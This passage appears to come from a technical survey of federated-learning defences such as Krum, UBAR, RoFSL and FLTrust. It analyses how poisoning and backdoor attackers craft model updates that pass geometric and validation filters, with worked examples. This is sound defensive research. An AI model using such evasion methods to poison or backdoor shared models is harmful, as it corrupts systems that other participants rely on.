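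This also suggests why the loss works better than the error rate here. When the server leaves out one malicious update, the trimmed mean discards an honest value in its place, and the aggregate moves about 0.03 standard deviations against the attack in every parameter. An honest update is high in some parameters and low in others, so leaving it out doesn't move the aggregate in a consistent direction. The loss responds to these small shifts, so LFR can use it to rank the updates, while the error rate on 100 examples probably doesn't change for most of them.

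Fang and colleagues attribute the cases where a filter raises the error to the removal of honest updates. The column without an attack supports a more specific explanation, that removing them does harm mainly by raising the attackers' share of the updates that remain. In that column, every update the server removes is honest, yet the error doesn't change, even when the union removes up to 40 of them. Losing honest data therefore does little harm in this experiment. If ERR removes 20 honest updates and no malicious ones, the attackers' share rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Under the trim attack, this moves the median from about 0.32 to about 0.43 standard deviations from the honest mean.

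### Why leave-one-out tests fail with Krum

The paper doesn't explain why the filters help Krum so little. The following analysis points to the near-copies that the compromised clients send.

Krum outputs a single update, so leaving out any other update usually changes nothing. If the selected update is malicious and is left out, Krum can select one of its near-copies, which has almost the same loss. A leave-one-out test would therefore show a difference close to zero for all 100 updates, honest or not.

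The earlier example with 10,000 parameters shows how stable this can be. The colluders' update was about 104σ from each honest update, while honest updates were about 141σ from one another. With 100 clients and f = 20, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. A colluder's neighbours are 19 identical copies at distance zero and 59 honest updates, so its score is about 643,000σ². An honest client's neighbours are the 20 colluders and 58 other honest updates, so its score is about 1,378,000σ².

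If the server removes one colluder, Krum counts only 77 neighbours. Each remaining colluder then has 18 copies and the same 59 honest neighbours, so its score doesn't change. Even a single remaining colluder would win, so the server would have to remove all 20 to make Krum choose an honest update. It would have to find them among 100 updates with almost identical test results. If it removed 20 updates at random, 16 colluders would remain on average.

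Real updates are less regular than this, and the colluders' advantage may be small in some rounds. In those rounds, removing a few copies could be enough to make Krum select an honest update. This may explain why the error fell at all, and why the union, which removes more updates, lowered it most.

Zeno's test avoids this problem because it scores each update separately, so all 20 near-copies would get nearly the same bad score. The validation test therefore has to suit the aggregation rule. A leave-one-out test is informative when every update contributes a little to the result, but much less so when the rule selects one update from a group of copies.

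These experiments also assume an attacker who ignores the filter. Fang and colleagues add that both defences slow learning from new data, because the server may mistake updates based on such data for malicious ones.

### UBAR and networks without a server

Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed UBAR in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) for networks whose nodes exchange models directly. Each node trains on its own data, sends its complete model to its neighbours and combines their models with its own. No server can inspect all the models, and each honest node ends up with a slightly different model.

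With plain averaging, one malicious node can control nodes it isn't directly connected to. Guo and colleagues prove that it can add any vector to the model of a node τ steps away in τ rounds. To do this, it multiplies the vector by |N| + 1 for each node along the path, where |N| is that node's number of neighbours. If every node has nine neighbours and the target is three steps away, the attacker has to send 1,000 times the intended change.

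UBAR replaces the average with the following rule:

1. Node i measures the distance between its own model and each neighbour's model. It keeps the nearest fraction ρ of its neighbours, where ρ is the fraction it assumes to be honest.
2. It measures the loss of its own model and of the remaining candidates on its current batch of training data. It keeps the candidates whose loss is no higher than its own.
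3. It averages these models. If no candidate passes, it falls back on the one with the lowest loss.
4. It mixes the result with its own model, in equal parts in the experiments, and takes a gradient step on its own data.

For example, suppose a node has a loss of 1.0 and ten neighbours, and ρ is 0.4. The four nearest neighbours have losses of 0.9, 0.95, 1.1 and 3.0. The node averages the models with losses of 0.9 and 0.95. If all four losses were above 1.0, it would use the model with the lowest loss.

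The distance stage needs little computation and reduces the number of models the node has to test. The loss stage is meant to reject harmful models that lie close to the node's own. Guo and colleagues argue that a node's own model is a safer reference than the median or mean of its neighbours' models, because attackers can't manipulate it. Attackers can still influence it indirectly, though, because half of it came from neighbours in the previous round. An attack that succeeds once therefore also shifts the reference.

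The rule also rejects many honest models. With ρ = 0.4, the distance stage removes 60 per cent of the neighbours even when nobody attacks. If honest nodes have similar data and equally good models, about half of the remaining candidates will have a higher loss than the node's own model by chance, so the node uses about a fifth of its honest neighbours. The proportion may be lower, because a model tends to have a lower loss on its own training data than other models do.

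### Tests of UBAR by its developers

Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 30 honest nodes, connected any two nodes with probability 0.4, and added Byzantine nodes until these made up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the network. They assumed ρ = 0.4 throughout. They measured the accuracy of the worst honest node, a stricter measure than the average.

The experiments used three attacks. In the Gaussian attack, Byzantine nodes sent random vectors. In the bit-flip attack, they reversed the signs of their models' parameters. In the Mhamdi attack, they collected the other nodes' models and designed a harmful one that stayed close to those models.

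UBAR trained successfully in all these tests. Every other robust rule failed under the bit-flip and Mhamdi attacks when half of the nodes were Byzantine. The coordinate-wise median failed on CIFAR-10 under the Mhamdi attack when only 10 per cent were. Krum also failed under the Gaussian attack at 50 per cent, a proportion its guarantee does not cover.

The experiments don't show how much each stage contributes, because Guo and colleagues did not test either one alone. Random vectors and sign-reversed models are usually far from a node's own model, so the distance stage alone should reject most of them. Of the three attacks, only the Mhamdi attack clearly requires the loss stage.

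Some of the competing rules also performed poorly without an attack. The coordinate-wise median failed to converge with 50 honest nodes, even though their data were IID, and again with 30 nodes when the connection probability was 0.6. This suggests that the other rules weren't well suited to the training setup, which makes UBAR's lead under attack harder to interpret.

UBAR needs much less computation than Krum because each node compares its neighbours' models only with its own. With 12 neighbours, UBAR computes 12 distances and the losses of about five candidates, while Krum computes 66 distances. The table shows the average time per iteration on CIFAR-10. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select several models and then, for each parameter, averages the values near the median. BRIDGE adapts coordinate-wise trimming to networks without a server.

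| Rule | Aggregation time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.26 |
| BRIDGE | 0.43 |
| UBAR | 0.55 |
| Krum | 4.36 |
| Bulyan | 16.22 |

Training itself took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds. An iteration with UBAR therefore took about six times as long as one with plain averaging, even though UBAR was eight times as fast as Krum.

### Can UBAR tolerate any number of bad nodes?

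Guo and colleagues claim that UBAR works with an "arbitrary number of faulty nodes". But they test it with at most 50 per cent faulty nodes. In their setup, they assume that fewer than 60 per cent of any honest node's neighbours are Byzantine, which matches ρ = 0.4.

A limit on the whole network doesn't ensure this for each node. With 30 honest and 30 Byzantine nodes and a connection probability of 0.4, an honest node has about 24 neighbours. If Byzantine nodes connect at the same rate as honest ones, more than 60 per cent of the neighbours will be Byzantine by chance for about 15 per cent of honest nodes. For those nodes, the distance stage must keep some Byzantine models even if all the honest ones are closer.

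For a node that doesn't know its fraction of honest neighbours, Guo and colleagues suggest assuming that only one is honest, so ρ = 1/|N|. This setting is meant for the most hostile networks, but it gives the least protection because the loss test no longer has any effect. The distance stage leaves a single candidate, which the node uses if its loss is no higher than the node's own and which the fallback selects otherwise. An attacker that sends the nearest model, however harmful, therefore supplies half of the node's next one.

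The fallback causes a similar problem with larger values of ρ. If the distance stage selects only Byzantine models, the node must accept at least one of them. The node would be safer keeping its own model when no candidate passes, but a node with unusual data might then stop learning from the others.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* that UBAR has no theoretical guarantee that every honest node will learn an accurate model. They also criticise it for requiring the fraction of malicious neighbours to be known.

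### UBAR on uneven data

Guo and colleagues used IID data and acknowledged that other distributions would make it harder to tell honest neighbours from malicious ones. Experiments in *VALID* (2024) later confirmed this. A high loss may come from either an attack or different data, so UBAR rejected useful models and lost accuracy on non-IID data even without an adversary. Adding one node that sent Gaussian noise made almost no further difference, so UBAR still resisted this attack.

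Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, ran a harder test on CIFAR-10 with 100 nodes, of which 33 were Byzantine. They sorted the images by class and gave each node one part, so a node typically held a single class. UBAR failed completely, with or without an attack. A node with only pictures of cats can get a very low loss by always predicting "cat", and a neighbour's more general model will have a higher loss on those pictures.

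Elkordy and colleagues suggest that each node ends up with only its own model, so nothing spreads through the network. This doesn't account for UBAR's fallback, which would still bring in one neighbour's model per round, but that model would be the one that best suits the node's own class and may be of little use for the other nine classes. UBAR's accuracy stayed low even when all nodes shared 5 per cent of the data.

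Basil uses validation without a geometric test. It arranges the nodes in a ring, and they train one after another. In the experiments, each node kept the latest models from the ten nodes before it, tested them on a batch of its own data and continued training the one with the lowest loss. With IID data, Basil was about 16 percentage points more accurate than UBAR under the Gaussian attack. It needed about 100 rounds to match the best accuracy UBAR reached in 500.

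This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of UBAR's distance stage, so it can't show whether the stage is necessary. Even without an attack, Basil learned much faster than UBAR, because a model in the ring collects the training steps of many nodes in one round. On data sorted by class, Basil too failed under attack unless the nodes shared some data. Both methods evaluate models by their loss on one node's data, so changing the network structure doesn't solve this problem.

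The most recent test, *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), compared UBAR and 12 other defences against backdoor attacks in networks that by default had 20 clients with ten neighbours each and moderately uneven data. It concludes that robust methods for serverless networks can fail when as few as 15 per cent of clients (three out of 20) are malicious. The attackers knew the aggregation rules, and some optimised their triggers, while earlier evaluations had mostly used fixed ones. *BackDFL* also lists UBAR as having no public implementation, so independent tests may differ from the original in details such as the fallback.

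### RoFSL and server learning

RoFSL, by Mai and colleagues, returns to a central server and uses the server's data twice, for filtering updates and for training the model. Each round has these steps:

1. The server samples 20 clients, which train on their own data for two passes and return their updates.
2. It filters the updates with either an angle filter or a loss filter.
3. It computes the geometric median of the remaining updates.
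4. It clips the result to a maximum length of 1.
5. It trains the resulting model for two passes over its own data, which takes ten gradient steps, and limits the length of this change as well. This step is server learning.

The angle filter keeps an update if its cosine similarity with −∇f₀ is at least zero, where f₀ is the loss on the server's data. The loss filter ranks updates by the first-order score from Zeno++ and removes the lowest-scoring half. This score is the predicted fall in f₀ minus ρ times the squared length of the update, with ρ = 0.1. Unlike Zeno++, RoFSL doesn't rescale the updates before scoring them, so their length affects the ranking.

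A weight, γ, multiplies the server's loss during server learning. Apart from a small regularisation term, this has the same effect as multiplying the server's step size by γ, so γ = 0.05 makes each step a twentieth of its normal size. With γ = 0, the server uses its data only for filtering.

The server used the imperfect datasets described earlier. Half of the attackers flipped their labels and multiplied their learning rate by a random factor between 0.1 and 2.1. The other half reversed the sign of their update and multiplied it by a random factor between 0.1 and 10.1.

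The table shows the accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3, with the geometric median in every case.

| Compromised fraction | Server learning | No filter | Angle filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | none | 73.8 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| b = 0 | γ = 0.05 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| b = 0.3 | none | 66.1 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| b = 0.3 | γ = 0.05 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| b = 0.6 | none | 9.0 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
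| b = 0.6 | γ = 0.05 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 53.6 |

At b = 0.3, server learning alone raised accuracy by 0.2 points and the loss filter alone lowered it by 9.5 points, but together they raised it by 4.2 points. At b = 0.6, neither was much use alone, but the combination reached 53.6 per cent. A model trained only on the server's data reached about 22 per cent, so those data alone can't account for this result.

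The combination reduces accuracy somewhat when nobody attacks. With server learning, the loss filter lowered accuracy from 74.1 to 71.6 per cent at b = 0 because it always removes half of the updates.

### Why the filters hurt without server learning

The removal of honest updates, which Mai and colleagues blame for the harm, probably explains only part of it. There are at least two other possible causes.

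One drawback of filtering is that fewer updates reach the geometric median. At b = 0.3, a random sample of ten clients has a Byzantine majority in nearly 5 per cent of rounds, or about 70 of the 1,500, compared with about 24 for samples of 20, as calculated earlier. Choosing half of the updates at random would therefore make training less safe, so a filter is worth using only if it removes attackers often enough to more than make up for this.

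The score can also favour attackers. Suppose a typical honest update has length 0.5 and a predicted fall in the server's loss of 0.2. Its score is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.175. Suppose also that a compromised client has unusual data, and its honest update would have had the same length but a predicted rise of 0.2. The client reverses this update and multiplies it by five, so the prediction becomes a fall of 1.0. The length is now 2.5, so the score is 1.0 − 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.375, more than twice the typical honest update's score. This can happen more often the worse the server's data represent the clients.

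The angle filter has the same flaw, since reversing an update with a negative cosine similarity makes the similarity positive. It also ignores an update's length, which may help explain why its accuracy fell even further, to 43.2 per cent.

How server learning fixes this is less clear. It may repair the damage after a bad round by moving the model back towards a lower loss on the server's data. It may also make the filter more accurate. Without server learning, the gradient ∇f₀ may largely reflect differences between the server's and clients' images, which are weak evidence of whether a client is honest. Training on the server's images would reduce this part of the gradient.

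The loss filter with server learning did 4 points better than the unfiltered runs. Repairing bad rounds could explain a recovery to the level of those runs, but the further gain suggests that the filter also selected updates better. Mai and colleagues don't report how many honest and malicious updates it removed, so the experiments don't show whether it did.

### Why averaging failed

In tests without server learning, Mai and colleagues also replaced the geometric median with a plain average. At b = 0.3, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11–12 per cent, close to random guessing, with or without the loss filter.

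A rough calculation shows why averaging fails without a filter. A sample of 20 clients contains on average 14 honest clients, three sign flippers and three label flippers. The sign flippers reverse their updates and multiply them by 5.1 on average. If all updates start with the same length and direction, the sign flippers contribute −15.3 against +14 from the honest clients. The label flippers add little useful information. The average therefore makes almost no progress or points the wrong way, and clipping its length afterwards doesn't change its direction.

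The loss filter would prevent this if it removed every strong sign flipper. But if it misses even one, so that the ten remaining updates include a reversed update multiplied by ten, that update outweighs the other nine. The geometric median limits the influence of such an update however long it is, which is why it reached 56.6 per cent with the same filter.

Mai and colleagues describe averaging with the loss filter as similar to Zeno++, but only Zeno++ rescales each update to the length of the server's own step. That rescaling would cancel the sign flipper's factor, so the failure of averaging with the loss filter doesn't show that Zeno++ would fail in the same way. The reported tests of averaging with a filter don't include server learning, so it remains unclear whether RoFSL needs the geometric median once it has both the filter and server learning.

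### How the angle filter stopped training

Server learning can also make a filter worse. On EMNIST with α = 0.3 and no attackers, the angle filter reached 85.1 per cent accuracy with γ = 0.05, but only 68.4 per cent with γ = 0.5 and 61.1 per cent with γ = 1. At b = 0.3, its accuracy was 35.1 per cent with γ = 0.5 and 35.6 per cent with γ = 1.

The server's training steps had moved the model into what Mai and colleagues call a local trap of the server's loss. From there, updates that improved the model for the clients went against the server's descent direction, so the filter rejected every sampled update. With no client updates to aggregate, the server could only continue training on its own 900 examples, which kept the model in the trap, and the next round began with the same problem.

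Larger weights didn't always make this worse. With γ = 2 and no attackers, accuracy was back at 82.9 per cent, so an operator couldn't rely on a simple rule such as keeping γ below a certain value.

### How much the server's weight matters

Mai and colleagues find weights between 0.05 and 1 effective and conclude that tuning should not be difficult. This holds for the loss filter at b = 0.3, where accuracy varied by less than 4 points over that range on both datasets. It holds less well at b = 0.6, as the table shows.

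| Dataset | γ = 0 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, α = 0.1 | 2.2 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| EMNIST, α = 0.3 | 2.2 | 20.7 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 11.8 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 35.4 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 9.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 39.3 |

EMNIST has 45 classes in this experiment, so random guessing would achieve 2.2 per cent accuracy. With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.05 was far too small on EMNIST but the best choice on CIFAR-10. A weight of 0.1 worked reasonably well in all four cases, but the server wouldn't normally have the representative test set needed to find this out.

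The results at b = 0.6 are also much better on EMNIST than on CIFAR-10. The best EMNIST results are within about 8 points of the accuracy with no attack and no filtering, while on CIFAR-10 the gap is at least 20 points. Even a perfect filter could not remove every attacker at b = 0.6, because the filter always keeps half of the updates and on average fewer than half are honest.

All these figures are averages of only three runs. At b = 0.3, the 4-point gain on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3 is large compared with the reported deviations of 1.1 points without a filter and 0.5 with the loss filter. The gains on EMNIST at b = 0.3 are only about 2 points, but they are also larger than the deviations. At b = 0.6, the deviations on CIFAR-10 reach 8 points, so small differences between weights mean little.

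The networks had only two convolutional layers. Mai and colleagues compared RoFSL with variants of itself rather than with FLTrust or other combined defences, and they left a theoretical analysis to future work. The attackers followed fixed procedures and did not try to pass the filter, although an attacker with similar data could estimate the gradient used to compute the score.

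## Harmful updates that pass both tests

Unlike the attackers in the RoFSL experiments, an attacker who knows the defence can search for the most harmful update that both tests accept. Each test accepts updates within a region of parameter space, so the harm a combined defence allows depends on which updates fall in both regions.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and honest updates centre on (1, 0). The geometric test accepts any update within a distance of 1 from that centre. The validation test accepts any update whose first coordinate is positive, because only the first parameter affects the loss on the server's data. The update (0.2, 0.6) passes both tests, because its distance from the centre is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 and its first coordinate is 0.2.

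If 30 per cent of the updates are copies of this one and the rest average (1, 0), the overall average is (0.76, 0.18). Progress along the first axis slows by about a quarter, which an operator could mistake for ordinary slow training. The model also drifts by 0.18 per round along the second axis, where the validation data cannot measure the harm.

The validation test adds nothing to the geometric test in this example. The disc that the geometric test accepts touches the line of zero progress only at the origin, so every other update in the disc makes progress. An attacker who only wants to cause drift can send (1, 1), which makes as much progress as the honest average and moves the overall average to (1, 0.3).

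How far the model drifts depends on whether honest clients' updates correct it. Suppose the second parameter affects their loss, so that when it is off by y, their updates include a correction of −ky. If the attackers stay 0.6 above the honest centre, the net drift is 0.18 − ky per round, and y settles at 0.18/k, which is 1.8 for k = 0.1. If k is zero, the drift continues indefinitely. The most dangerous axes are therefore those that honest clients' data do not constrain either.

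### Tighter thresholds, ranking and norm penalties

A smaller radius limits each bad update, but it also removes honest ones. Suppose honest updates vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each axis, and 30 of 100 clients are compromised. The attackers all send (1, r), the point on the edge of the accepted disc directly above its centre.

| Radius r | Honest updates rejected | Attackers' share after filtering | Drift per round |
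|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 14% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 78% | 0.20 |

Halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 reduces the drift by only about a fifth, because more than half of the remaining updates then come from attackers.

A stricter validation threshold limits the slowdown but not the drift. Requiring progress of at least 0.5 would exclude the update (0.2, 0.6) but not (1, 1), and would also reject 16 per cent of honest updates.

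Ranking updates by progress can increase the harm. If the server keeps the 50 updates with the most progress, the attackers can send (1.6, 0.8), which is still within a distance of 1 and makes more progress than about 88 per cent of honest updates. The server then keeps all 30 bad updates and only 20 honest ones. The drift is 0.48 per round, twice what it would be if the server averaged the updates from all 100 clients.

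The norm penalty in Zeno's score amounts to a geometric test here. If an update (x, y) makes progress x, its score is x − ρ(x² + y²), and requiring a score of at least zero is the same as requiring

(x − 1/(2ρ))² + y² ≤ 1/(4ρ²).

The updates accepted under the penalty form a disc that passes through the origin. With ρ = 0.5, this is the same disc that the geometric test already accepts, so the penalty changes nothing. With ρ = 1, the disc has half the radius, but the honest average lies on its edge and more than half of the honest updates fail.

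### Uneven data widen both regions

The server could instead set each threshold so that 95 per cent of honest updates pass. The thresholds then depend on how much honest updates differ, and they differ widely when the data are non-IID. The table shows the most harm attackers can do in the two-parameter example when they make up 30 per cent of clients, ignoring the small effect of false rejections on their share. They can cause the largest drift or the slowest progress, but not both at once.

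| Standard deviation of honest updates | Radius | Least progress accepted | Largest drift per round | Slowest average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.4 | −0.64 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 4.9 | −2.29 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

With a standard deviation of 1, the validation test has to accept some updates that go backwards, because honest clients also send them. With a standard deviation of 2, attackers can almost stop training. The server could prevent this by rejecting more updates, but it would then also reject more honest ones, mainly from the clients with the most unusual data.

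### Backdoors and clean validation data

A compromised client that plants a backdoor usually trains on ordinary examples as well. Its update can therefore lower the loss on clean data about as much as an honest update does, so a validation filter can measure that loss correctly and still accept the update. Increasing the validation set from 100 to 10,000 clean examples would make the measurement more precise, but the filter would still not test the model on inputs with the trigger. Honest clients' data contain no triggers either, so training on them does not directly correct the backdoor, which corresponds to a k close to zero.

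The server could add examples with likely triggers to its data, but it would have to guess what the triggers look like, and the range of possibilities is wide. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025), the triggers are whole images unrelated to the model's task. In one experiment, the clients train a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attackers want it to assign any handwritten digit from MNIST to a class they choose.

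The plain form of this attack is easy to detect because training on digits moves a model far from the honest ones. FLAME and Multi-Krum both caught most of the malicious updates. In the stealthy version, the attackers also keep each malicious model close, in distance and angle, to a model that the same client has trained on clean data. Nearly 100 per cent of the digits then received the attackers' label under both defences. The attackers did not see other clients' models or know which defence the server used.

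FLAME and Multi-Krum are geometric defences, so these two results do not test a combined defence. A loss test on photographs would probably not have helped much, since the malicious models remain accurate on photographs and the validation set would contain no digits.

Xu and colleagues propose BNGuard, a defence that uses the batch-normalisation layers found in many image classifiers. These layers keep a running mean and variance of the values that pass through them. Training on digits shifts both, especially in the first such layer, and BNGuard clusters the clients' models by their running means and variances. Xu and colleagues report that it resists the stealthy attack better than existing defences. It only works for models with these layers, though, and an attacker who knew about it could try to match the statistics too.

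An attacker who tries to avoid detection may produce a backdoor that rarely works, as happened in the FLShield experiments when clients poisoned only a few images per batch. A combined defence doesn't need to reject every harmful update if the ones that pass both tests are too weak to plant a working backdoor.

### Classes missing from the validation data

If the server has no images of frogs, as in the earlier example, a validation test may reject an honest client and miss an attack on the frog class. The table gives hypothetical changes in loss for a model with ten equally common classes. Negative numbers mean that the loss falls.

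| Update | Change in loss on the other nine classes | Change in loss on frogs | Average change over ten classes | Validation result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client with mostly frogs | +0.05 | −1.0 | −0.055 | Fail |
| Attack on frogs | −0.02 | +2.0 | +0.182 | Pass |

The geometric test is unlikely to correct this mistake, because it also tends to reject unusual honest updates. The attacker's data may be ordinary except for wrong labels on the frogs, so the attacker's update may look normal.

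These errors also reinforce each other. In the two-parameter example, the honest clients with frogs supply the correction −ky. If the filter excludes them, k falls to zero and the deviation grows steadily instead of staying limited.

Adding a few frogs to the validation set helps only a little if the server averages the loss over all examples. If frogs make up 1 per cent of the set, raising their loss by 2 adds 0.02 to the average, which an average improvement of slightly more than 0.02 on the other examples would offset. FLShield prevents this by scoring each class separately, but the validators need enough examples of every class. Clients who act as validators may have examples of rare classes that the server lacks, although the result for such a class may then depend on a handful of reports.

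### Matching several metrics at once

In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) argue that earlier tests of adaptive attacks were too weak to challenge the defences. They found no earlier work in which attackers adapted to several metrics at once, although nothing prevents a real attacker from doing so. If the attacker only adds the metrics together, a metric with very small values has almost no influence on the attacker's training. They therefore define a "strong adaptive adversary", which gives every metric comparable weight. Its update must look like an honest one on all the metrics the server uses and still carry the backdoor.

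This attacker circumvented all nine existing defences that Krauß and Dmitrienko tested. They count a backdoor as successful if it works on more than 60 per cent of inputs with the trigger. The nine defences also performed poorly when different clients held different classes. Cao and colleagues had tested FLTrust on moderately uneven data in 2020, so Krauß and Dmitrienko overstate when they say that nobody had previously evaluated a defence on data that differed between clients.

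The MESAS defence puts updates through a cascade of six metrics and uses statistical tests in place of fixed thresholds. It uses metrics that affect one another, so that an attacker who improves one makes another worse. In experiments with nine kinds of backdoor and three datasets, MESAS consistently detected the strong adaptive attackers and added an average of 24 seconds of computation. It still requires an honest majority in each round.

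MESAS has no validation test, so the experiments support combining several measurements of the updates but do not test combining them with trusted data. The attackers in these experiments failed to find an update that passes all six metrics and carries a working backdoor, but one may still exist.

Wang and colleagues used an untargeted attack called Faker to test defences that do use trusted data. Faker makes the malicious model's parameters differ as much as possible from those of the client's honest model while keeping an acceptable similarity score. The attacker knows the defence but sees only its own data and the models it receives. DiverseFL trains a clean model on the server's data and rejects clients whose models point away from it or have an abnormal length. FLTrust and DiverseFL each had 100 clean examples. The table shows the error rate in per cent on MNIST with 100 clients, each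 holding five of the ten digits.

| Defence | No attack | 1 attacker | 5 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 48 | 54 | 60 | 66 |
| FLAME | 10 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| FLTrust | 9 | 10 | 41 | 90 |
| DiverseFL | 9 | 13 | 36 | 66 |

The results for FLTrust are much worse than in its original tests, where its error on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack was 20 per cent. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues describe FLTrust as comparing whole models, while the original compares updates. As with FLGQM, comparing whole models would make the angle test much weaker. FLTrust's error also did not rise steadily as the data became more uneven. With 20 attackers, it was 12 per cent when clients held all ten digits, 90 per cent when they held five and 34 per cent when they held two.

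FLTrust and DiverseFL use trusted data only to compute a reference, so this experiment didn't test a combined defence either. A separate loss test might have helped considerably, because an attack that reduces a classifier to random guessing must at some point raise the loss on representative data, which a backdoor need not do.

### Attackers who don't communicate

Many attacks assume that compromised clients share information and coordinate their updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers this unrealistic for large systems, because if 20 per cent of a million clients were compromised, 200,000 devices would have to stay in constant contact. In its attack, the compromised clients have a common goal but never communicate. They don't know the defence, and each sees only its own data and the global models the server broadcasts.

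Each compromised client estimates the normal variation between honest updates from how much the global model has changed in previous rounds, then keeps its malicious update within that estimate. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the stronger of two versions of the attack removed when 20 per cent of clients were compromised. Purchase-100 is a set of customer purchase records in 100 classes.

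| Rule | Purchase-100 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.5 | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 36.3 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

FLTrust, the only defence in the comparison that used trusted data, lost at most 8.8 points to this attack in any of the eight main tests. It lost up to 12.3 points to an older attack in which the compromised clients do cooperate. No defence in the experiment paired a geometric filter with a separate loss test.

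These results are encouraging for trusted data, but the attack mainly pushes the model back along the direction of honest progress, which corresponds to the first axis in the two-parameter example and is measured directly by the trusted data. The tests provide much less evidence about drift along other axes. Most of the tests also used IID data, and the server's 100 examples were a random, class-balanced sample of the training data. When Mouri and colleagues raised the bias of the server's data towards one class from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy on Purchase-100 fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent.

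### Attackers who follow a coordinator

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) studies an attack in which a coordinating server collects the compromised clients' updates, simulates the defence and selects changes to them that the defence is likely to accept. It favours changes that also cause the defence to reject honest clients. The coordinator has access to the aggregation rule and the defence but not to the honest clients' updates, which it estimates from those of the compromised clients.

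The main target was MUD-HoG, a defence that checks each client's past gradients for suspicious patterns. With 10 per cent of clients compromised, accuracy fell from 91.4 to 67.5 per cent on MNIST and from 69.9 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. In the worst case on MNIST, it fell to 9.2 per cent, slightly below random guessing.

Central coordination contributed a lot to this. On Fashion-MNIST with 10 per cent of clients compromised, a single coordinator kept accuracy below 35 per cent. When three independent coordinators split the same number of compromised clients, accuracy recovered to nearly 75 per cent. With 30 per cent compromised, the model collapsed in both cases.

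The attack often worked even when the coordinator simulated the wrong defence. With 20 per cent of clients compromised, an attack designed for MUD-HoG also reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent under the trimmed mean and under FoolsGold, which down-weights clients with very similar updates. Under Krum, however, accuracy recovered to 60–70 per cent after roughly 20 rounds of disruption.

More uneven data did not always help the attackers. With 20 per cent of clients compromised, accuracy stayed at 10 per cent for α between 0.5 and 0.9, but slowly recovered to about 30 per cent at α = 0.3, where the data were more uneven. Shaaban and colleagues suggest that greater variation among honest updates partly dilutes the attack. Wide thresholds therefore let a wider range of malicious updates pass, but a particular attack may not benefit from this.

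None of the defences in these tests used trusted data. A coordinator could only approximate a validation filter, because it wouldn't have the server's examples. If the compromised clients held similar data, the approximation might still be good enough, so keeping the validation set secret may not protect the model.

### A combined defence against varied attacks

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a combined defence called Hybrid-R. In each round, the server runs several robust aggregation rules and applies the result with the lowest loss on 100 held-out examples. A second version, Hybrid-NR, uses no trusted data and passes the rules' results to a final robust rule.

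The experiments used 30 clients with uneven data and six attack methods, sometimes with two combined or alternated. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, both versions lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy on average across the methods, even with 30 to 50 per cent of clients compromised. Hybrid-NR, the version without trusted data, did about as well as Hybrid-R, so most of the benefit may come from using several aggregation rules. Hybrid-R sometimes did worse, and Yue and colleagues suspect that it overfitted because it reused the same 100 examples.

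Selecting the result with the lowest loss also can't prevent drift that the loss doesn't measure. In the two-parameter example, if one rule gives (0.76, 0) and another gives (0.8, 0.3), Hybrid-R selects the second because it makes more progress. Two of the six attacks were targeted, but the study measures harm by the change in test accuracy, and a backdoor can work even when that change is small.

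Yue and colleagues then designed a stronger attack, Trapsetter, and tested it against the hybrid defence. Trapsetter steers training towards a model that is fairly close to the original but performs poorly. They report that it has 5 to 15 per cent more impact than other recent attacks. They assumed, pessimistically, that the attackers could see all clients' data.

Yue and colleagues left the most common combined design, in which an update must pass every test, out of their study because different rules often disagree when the data are uneven, and sometimes no update might pass them all.

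### Does each new metric constrain a new direction?

A natural reply to all these attacks is to add more metrics, since each additional test can only shrink the overlap if the other thresholds stay the same. But a new metric may not add any information. For an update u and a reference r,

‖u − r‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖r‖² − 2‖u‖‖r‖ cos(u, r).

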